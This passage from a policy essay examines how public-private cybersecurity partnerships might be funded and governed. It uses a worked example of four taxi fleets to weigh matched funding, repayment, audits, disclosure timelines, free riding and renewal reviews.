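A common objection to partnerships is that they pay companies for work the companies would do anyway. Large companies do sometimes organise their own defence. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) describes an alliance that JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and others launched in February 2026, when some operators of essential services were losing faith in federal help.

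The problem is less obvious with the four taxi fleets. Suppose the shared defence removes a little over a third of each fleet's risk, whatever the company does itself. Each company then gains less from its own security work, so its best budget under the earlier formula falls from €1.08 million to €0.76 million. The risk settles at about 2.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, and the outsiders' gain drops from €6.96 million to about €3.9 million. The defence is still worth buying, but part of its benefit goes to the companies as savings on their own security.

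Matched funding deals with this if only new money counts under the contract. The government could pay €1 for every €2 that the companies add to what they already spend, up to €1 million. Each company would have to show its security budgets for the previous three years and keep its own budget at €1.08 million. If it cut the budget, it would repay the matching share. An auditor should check that contributions are new spending, because a company can easily rename an existing team and count its salaries as a contribution.

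Repayment also makes sense when a partnership produces something a company can sell. Theori, for example, now sells a bug-finding system alongside its open-source work. A vehicle security contract could require a company that turns publicly funded work into a product to pay back 5 per cent of the product's sales until it has repaid the grant. DARPA chose open release instead, which gives the public a different kind of return and is simpler to enforce.

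Capture, in which the companies a partnership should supervise end up steering it, is harder to prevent. They might, for instance, write standards that their own products already meet. Current American plans carry this risk because the task force's chairman may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The companies know the technology best, and a standard written without them might be unworkable, but they shouldn't also decide whether they have met it.

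Gekker and colleagues suggest independent audits, perhaps under a joint board of government and industry. If companies held half the votes on that board, they could block an audit that might embarrass them. In the taxi contract, the city governments could choose the auditor, and the companies could comment on the findings but not veto them. A firm that helped write the requirements should not bid for the audit.

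Secrecy protects a partnership from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the partnership works. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a method of attacking a control centre would help criminals until every fleet had the fix. The contract could require the partners to publish annual figures for their spending, the number of serious flaws found and the average repair time. They could release the technical details of each flaw 90 days after the last fleet installed the fix. Where the work uses classified intelligence, an inspector with a security clearance could examine it and publish the conclusions.

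Free riding gets worse as more companies benefit. If a fifth fleet uses the same software, it benefits from every flaw the joint team finds but pays nothing. If one of the original four companies notices this and leaves, the other three together gain only €1.74 million. The minimum public share then rises from €0.68 million to €1.26 million, and the next company has even more reason to leave. The partners can reserve some benefits for members, such as early warnings and days at the test site, but they should not withhold a fix for a dangerous flaw, because that would endanger road users who had no say in whether the company paid. The permit fee is a better solution because every operating fleet has to pay it.

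Funding can also lapse. In April 2025 the US government's contract for running CVE, the public list that gives each known software flaw a number, came within hours of expiring before officials extended it. Security teams worldwide use these numbers to be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The danger is greater for SL5, because reaching it takes at least five years, longer than most governments last. Gekker and colleagues want multi-year funding and support from both main US parties. They cite a RAND analysis that found American partnerships often run for more than 20 years.

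A long commitment conflicts with the need to stop paying for things that don't work. Clinton wants regulations to expire if they fail a cost-benefit test, and the same rule should apply to the subsidies his members would receive. The taxi partnership could run for five years, with a decision on renewal at the end of the fourth. The partners could keep €3 million in reserve, enough for one more year, so that a late budget or a change of government wouldn't abruptly end the monitoring.

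The review should also check whether the public still needs to pay. Suppose that by then the law makes each company liable for injuries and property damage, so that an attack would cost it €110 million. By the earlier formula, each company would already have cut its own risk to 2.13 per cent, and the shared defence would remove about another 0.78 percentage points. That further reduction would be worth €0.86 million to each company and €3.44 million to the four together. They could pay the whole €3 million themselves, and the subsidy should end.
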